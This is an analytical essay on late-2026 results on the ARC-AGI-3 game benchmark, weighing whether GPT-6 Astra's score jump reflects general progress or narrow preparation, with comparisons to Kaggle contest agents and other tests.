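| Grok 4.5, 0.32% | Grok 4.7, 10.05% | 67 | 3.5 |

The Grok row is the least certain, because 0.32% amounts to only a few opening levels and ARC Prize doesn't label the harness for Grok 4.7. The other three rows all use the Standard harness. In each, a model that could do little in these games was followed within eight weeks by one that could do a lot. The record looks fairly smooth because the companies made these jumps at different times. Anthropic's came first, so OpenAI's similar jump in September raised the record less than it otherwise would have.

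Both views are therefore partly right. Astra's score was a sudden gain for OpenAI, but it doesn't stand out from the gains other models made around the same time.

GPT-6 Sol came out with Astra in September but scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, so scores didn't rise for all of OpenAI's new models. Less than four weeks later, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 48 points higher than GPT-6 Sol, nearly matching Astra despite being a smaller model. A change that fast suggests that OpenAI found something it could add late in development, perhaps by training the model on Astra's output or teaching it to keep better notes. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, and the effort settings for both Sol runs are missing.

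The fast rise was limited to the strongest models from a few companies, and many other models didn't improve much. ARC Prize's list seems to show the higher score when a model has two, so a low entry means the Standard score was no higher. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in mid-October, about the same as the launch models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% that month, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash went from 3.3% to 5.8% in five weeks.

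Astra's lead among those companies was brief. Gemini 4 Argon reached at least 49.8% within six weeks, and Fable 5.2 clearly passed Astra in November. Gemini 4 Carbon's 65.1% is too close to Astra's score to count as passing it. Models of this size take months to develop, so Anthropic and Google were almost certainly working on theirs before ARC Prize published Astra's score. This suggests that the companies progressed in parallel, although a model's score can still change a great deal in the last few weeks of development, as it did with GPT-6.1 Sol.

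The scores with better memory give more support to ARC Prize's view. On Hacker News, intenex quoted an estimate from OpenAI's launch material that Sol would score about 30% with retained reasoning. Astra at max scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. If the estimate is right, the step from Sol to Astra is 5.1 in log-odds, compared with 3.0 on the Standard harness. The exact number means little this close to 100%, because going from 98.6% to 99.9% adds 2.7 to the log-odds but is a difference of less than one game. Even so, Astra's lowest adapter score, 96.7% with no reasoning, would give a step of 4.2. Opus 5 has no adapter score, so it isn't known whether it had already closed part of that gap in July.

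### Progress on other tests

Astra improved much less on broader tests than on ARC-AGI-3, where its score was 3.0 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in log-odds. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, rose from 92.5% with GPT-5.6 to 95.0% with GPT-6, an increase of 0.4 in log-odds. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% for Sol to 72.6% for Astra, an increase of 0.3 in log-odds. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that Astra scored six points higher than Sol on its general index and tied with Claude Fable 5.1.

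There seems to be no published trend analysis of ARC-AGI-3 itself, but Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single index of capability. The best score on that index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Starting from the 136.6 scored by one of those models, o1-mini, that rate would give a best score of about 164 by Astra's release. MindStudio reports that Astra beat the previous high of 163 and puts it at the top of the historical trend line. It gives no exact score, but a result slightly above 163 would be almost exactly on the trend. Astra's general capability improved at the usual pace, although its gain on ARC-AGI-3 was very large for an OpenAI model.

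By December, small systems built for the games were doing well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The system ran for nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. Its model was a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open-weight model that kept walking to the goal with the wrong colour in LS20. The winning system scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

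These scores aren't comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because Frieder's agents could write code and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and one selected submission used weights trained by reinforcement learning. The scores still show that playing well no longer required one of the largest commercial models. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements in design, training and efficiency, none of which was enough alone.

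## The view that closed games say little about novelty in general

If a compressed open-weight model on one graphics card can score above 70% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, a high score may not require much general ability. Astra may have become very good at one kind of puzzle without becoming much better at handling other new situations.

Marcus made the sceptical case on 3 September. He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, but he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He thought it would do best in verifiable domains, where a rule or program can check answers. He also objected that enthusiasts but not sceptics had tried Astra before its release. He called his reaction very tentative, and he was making a prediction rather than reporting tests.

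He has grounds for this view, because each game has new rules but a familiar form. The board never exceeds 64 by 64 cells, nothing moves between turns, and the first level teaches the basics that later levels build on. A player used to this form knows a good deal before the first move, including that a solution exists and that ordinary people have found it within half an hour.

Fixed rules also let a player test ideas in few actions. If a switch always works, one press that changes nothing is enough to rule it out, at least in that position. If a working switch responded only half the time, a player starting from even odds would need five presses without a response to be about 97% sure that the switch did nothing. ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra actions, so giving up on a switch after one try is a good habit there, though it would be a bad one on an unreliable website.

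ARC Prize agrees about these limits. In its Astra announcement, it wrote that the benchmark has "a tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and that it does not represent the open-endedness of the real world. These limits also make the test usable, because software can score a game automatically only if it has a definite end.

ARC-AGI-3's format leaves out many of the games covered by a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They listed ten tasks for AI, and a reader copied the list into gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. The fourth task is to learn the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours and then solve original puzzles in it. Astra does something close to this in ARC-AGI-3, but "almost any" would also include games with moving opponents, dialogue, three-dimensional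 space and luck.

On the other side, François Chollet said at the benchmark's launch that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Because he said this before the scores rose, it deserves more weight than praise given afterwards. But Chollet had also warned that scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted the benchmark, and such a rise would be weaker evidence of progress.

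GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence against treating the score as a general measure of how well a model handles novelty. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had finished the game Pokémon FireRed. FireRed is weak evidence because it is an old game with plenty of walkthroughs online. The conjecture is much stronger evidence, since there was no existing solution for Sol to copy. A model could therefore do original mathematics and still score 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Presumably, a model could also score high and still have serious weaknesses.

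### Whether OpenAI could have prepared Astra for the games

Memorising the hidden games is the crudest form of preparation, and it is very unlikely here. ARC Prize says that keeping the games hidden rules it out. OpenAI's servers had handled some of the Semi-Private games in earlier tests, but OpenAI's models had mostly got stuck early. Sol scored 7.8%, so its runs can have revealed few of the later levels. Astra finished nearly all of those levels with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI could not have memorised levels its models had never reached unless it obtained the games some other way, and there is no evidence of that.

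Training on *similar* games is much more plausible, and hiding the test set doesn't prevent it. A company could start from the 25 published games, have a coding model write thousands of variations, and train a new model by rewarding it for winning them. ARC Prize (2026) says that a team of human designers made every game by hand. Designers who work together tend to share habits, such as putting a bar at the edge of the screen to show the remaining moves, and a model could learn those habits without seeing a hidden game.

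ARC Prize does not discuss Astra's training data in its announcement, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether it trained Astra on games like these. Marcus complained in September that outsiders knew little about how the system worked. GPT-6.1 Sol's sudden improvement in September is equally consistent with such training and with better note-keeping.

The older ARC tests provide a precedent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous year's contest, concluded that the performance of leading models still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this had produced "new forms of benchmark contamination". Models receive these puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour that people see on screen. One sign of contamination was that models used the right colours without being told the code, according to *ARC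 Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a third-party summary of ARC Prize's analysis.

Knowing the colours suggests that the training data contained enough ARC material for a model to recognise the format from bare digits. It doesn't solve a puzzle or show that the model had seen the test puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 has had published games and recorded plays since March 2026, so later models could have picked up the same kind of knowledge even if no company set out to teach it.

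The older tests also show how far a narrow system can get. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best verified score by a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, at 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, according to Faisal, the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 contest showed 35.69% for a model with only 76 million parameters, which its developers had not built on any existing model. A model that small has almost no general knowledge. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but they are close enough to suggest that a system can learn a family of puzzles without learning much else.

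Banwait roughly measured how much knowing the family would help in ARC-AGI-3. Banwait wrote fixed rules for guessing what objects are for from a game's opening frame, developed them on two Public games, and checked them on the other 23. The number of cases varies because some checks apply only to certain games.

| Guess from the opening frame | Correct |
|---|---|
| Which object the player controls | 6 of 14 games |
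| Which bar counts the remaining moves | 10 of 20 games |
| Which objects respond to a click | 7 of 29 objects |
| What each available key will do to the board | 1 of 16 games |

Some guesses based on the designers' habits were worth trying, but a player who relied on them would have been wrong at least half the time. A model trained on thousands of similar games would surely guess better than rules developed on two games, so the table doesn't set an upper limit on how much preparation could help.

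Banwait also fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on its own successful plays. It then did worse on new games, because it had memorised particular routes across the board. If OpenAI did train Astra on similar games, it probably had to teach the model how to explore and test guesses, which is close to the skill ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far such a skill would transfer beyond these games. A different design team could find out by building games with other conventions, such as switches that sometimes fail or goals that change partway through.

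### What contestants achieved on one graphics card

ARC Prize's Kaggle contest is the clearest case of people openly building for the test. According to Banwait, entries had to run offline, finish within nine hours, and use open models that fit on one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with a system called The Duck, which scored 1.21%. In December the same team won the contest with 72.56%, about sixty times as much. The 75.56 that Frieder reported came from the public leaderboard, which entrants could see while they worked. Kaggle ranks the final entries separately, which is probably why that score did not win, even though it was higher than the winner's.

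Frieder had to compress the system's model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to fit it in storage before the system could play anything. By Frieder's count, the model has 176 billion parameters, which would take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Frieder removed some of the model's *experts*, the specialised parts of which it uses only a few at a time, and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. At that precision, even the full 176 billion would need only about 66 gigabytes. Frieder then trained the compressed model to imitate the original, to recover some of the lost quality.

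During a game, an agent works roughly like this:

1. It forms a guess about a rule and sends a short batch of actions to test it.
2. It writes the result to a file, as either a confirmed rule or a guess it has ruled out.
3. It saves any useful script, such as one that finds a route, so that it can run it again.
4. When its context fills up, it starts a new one and reads the files.

All learning during the test happens in the context and these files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning on recorded plays, so at least one entrant disclosed training on games of this kind.

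The agents had access to code and files, and the contest used different hidden games and let entrants try again, so the agents' scores can't be ranked against Astra's 62.7%. By Faisal's count, 8,466 teams sent in 98,208 entries across the two Kaggle contests, or nearly 12 per team. Picking the best of a dozen attempts raises a score through luck as well as improvement, whereas ARC Prize ran Astra once at each setting. But Astra had no nine-hour limit, and its best Standard run cost $26,098.

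The contest gives the sceptical view some support but does not settle the question. It shows that teams can reach a high score by working on this one family of games, even with a model much weaker than the leading commercial ones. But the games were hidden, so the agents had to discover the rules of each one by playing. Unlike Schema's developers, the Kaggle teams could not build their systems around the games used for scoring, so their results are better evidence of real learning, though only within this format.

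### Whether the difficulty lies in seeing the board

A sceptic could also argue that ARC-AGI-3 partly tests the trivial skill of reading a picture from thousands of numbers. Banwait argued in a November paper that perception, rather than planning, is the main limit on performance. If so, a better score might mean only that a model reads grids better.

Banwait built an agent called Sarbloh around this idea. Before the model sees the board, ordinary code groups the cells into objects and calculates facts about them, such as how many steps away an object is or whether one shape is a rotated copy of another. The model receives these facts as certain and each object's likely purpose as a guess, along with an action that would test the guess. In LS20, the game with the key and the turning tile, one of these facts is that the figure in the corner is a rotated, enlarged copy of the one inside the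 goal.

In one of several experiments supporting the paper's thesis, Banwait compared nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games. Each could earn up to 28 points for conveying things like the goal, the walls and a winning plan. A plain listing of the grid and its objects earned 3 points and used about 3,500 tokens, while a combination of facts, guesses and a map earned 25 with 370 tokens. Banwait wrote the answer key in advance but knew which presentation was which while grading. Also, a clear description of two frames does not necessarily mean better play.

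Another experiment used a harder level of LS20. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of actions when it had only screenshots, but cleared the level when given a written briefing on the objects and mechanics. This suggests that the model could plan. But the briefing also explained the rules, so the result can't show whether the model had failed to see the board or had seen it and failed to work out the rules.

Some of the action counts are also doubtful. Banwait reports that a model with code cleared LS20's first level in six actions. But Banwait also describes the turning tile on that board as six steps from the player, who must then walk to the goal, so the six actions can't be single key presses. They may be batches of moves sent by a script. Banwait also gives the human baseline as about 10 actions, but the official figure is 22.

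The two full runs on the Public set are more informative:

| | Perception briefing off | Perception briefing on |
|---|---|---|
| Levels cleared, out of 183 | 143 | 138 |
| Length of run | 8.2 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Median actions on cleared levels, compared with the human baseline | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Mean score | 59.4% | 63.5% |

With the briefing on, the agent used fewer actions but cleared slightly fewer levels, in less time. Banwait warns that there was only one run of each kind, and that the runs differed in other ways too. If perception were the main obstacle, removing it should help the agent clear more levels, and these runs show no sign of that.

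Banwait also broke down the 40.6 points that the run without the briefing lost. Extra actions on cleared levels accounted for 11.3 points, and levels that the agent failed or never reached accounted for the other 29.3, or 72%. Banwait attributes this larger share to misperception, but the breakdown shows only where the points were lost. In the recordings, the agent restated its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it cleared. An agent that saw every object correctly but misunderstood the rules would also keep restating its goal.

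Other contest results suggest that perception is not the main limit. Sarbloh scored 16.53 on the hidden Kaggle games with its perception code switched on. Its previous best was 10.98, before that code and some memory changes were added, so the perception code added at most 5.6 points. Frieder's system scored about 59 points more than Sarbloh with the same base model and hardware limits. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize in June that hand-built tools had made The Duck worse, although it credited part of its progress to letting the model see images as well as text.

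The Provider Adapter changes what a model remembers but, as far as ARC Prize describes it, not the frames the model sees. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, so it can read the boards. It may still lead Sol partly because it reads them better, but no published run separates that from better reasoning about the rules.

### Astra and Sol on other interactive work

If Astra had become much better at unfamiliar problems in general, it should also have done much better than Sol outside these games, but the results there are uneven.

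On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra's failure rate was only a fifth lower than Sol's. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, Astra lost three fifths fewer points than Sol. Astra was much faster on OSWorld, though, taking about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for Sol.

Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026).

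The Remote Labor Index comes closest to the open-ended work that Marcus had in mind. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports about 21% for Astra, level with Claude Opus 5.5, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Without a score for Sol, Astra's improvement over it is unknown. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

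| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | How a run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | The game ends in a win |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | The computer task is complete |
| Simulated company network | Never solved | Solved in every completed run | The model takes over the network |
| Remote Labor Index | – | About 21% | The work matches a professional's |

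Marcus's prediction fits part of this pattern. Astra does best on tasks with definite results, and it still falls short on roughly four in five freelance projects, where someone has to judge quality. OSWorld fits less well, because its tasks also have definite results and Astra gained little there. A better explanation may be that OSWorld uses ordinary software, which models know from training, so they have less to discover. Sol was also already doing fairly well on it, which left less room for a large gain.

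The network result is the best evidence against the narrowest sceptical view. A company network has little in common with a puzzle grid, and Astra succeeded consistently where its predecessor had failed completely. OpenAI may have improved the model's hacking skills separately, though, so the two gains could have different causes. Astra also did not improve on every test. A reader of Marcus's post, mancaded, noted that it scored below Sol on some of the tests that Artificial Analysis runs, but did not name them.

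The uneven pattern supports a limited form of scepticism. Astra also improved outside puzzle games, but the size of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 was a poor predictor of its gains elsewhere.

### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to add

ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports it plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The new test will aim at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without new ideas, according to Faisal. In the Astra announcement, ARC Prize mentioned open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) as possible subjects for future tests. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, also describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation.

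Because of this choice, the sceptics are right on one important point. A designer set the rules and goal of every ARC-AGI-3 game in advance. A player has to discover them but never has to come up with something the designer hadn't thought of, so even a perfect score would leave that ability untested.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a real skill, discovering unfamiliar rules, and in the spring no model could do this well under the Standard harness. ARC Prize still regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, and it has always planned to replace its tests as models master them.

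A model may also have abilities that no benchmark has tested. Faisal writes that ARC Prize pointed to two mathematical results from 2026, OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. ARC Prize thinks they show the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, applied to problems that people had already stated precisely. Proving the Riemann hypothesis very likely required a new idea. But others can check a proof, so these results also fit Marcus's expectation that AI would do best where answers are verifiable.

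ARC-AGI-4 will need a different scoring method. ARC-AGI-3's scoring relies on a goal the designer chose and on the number of actions people took to reach it, and neither is available when the best answer is one nobody has thought of yet.
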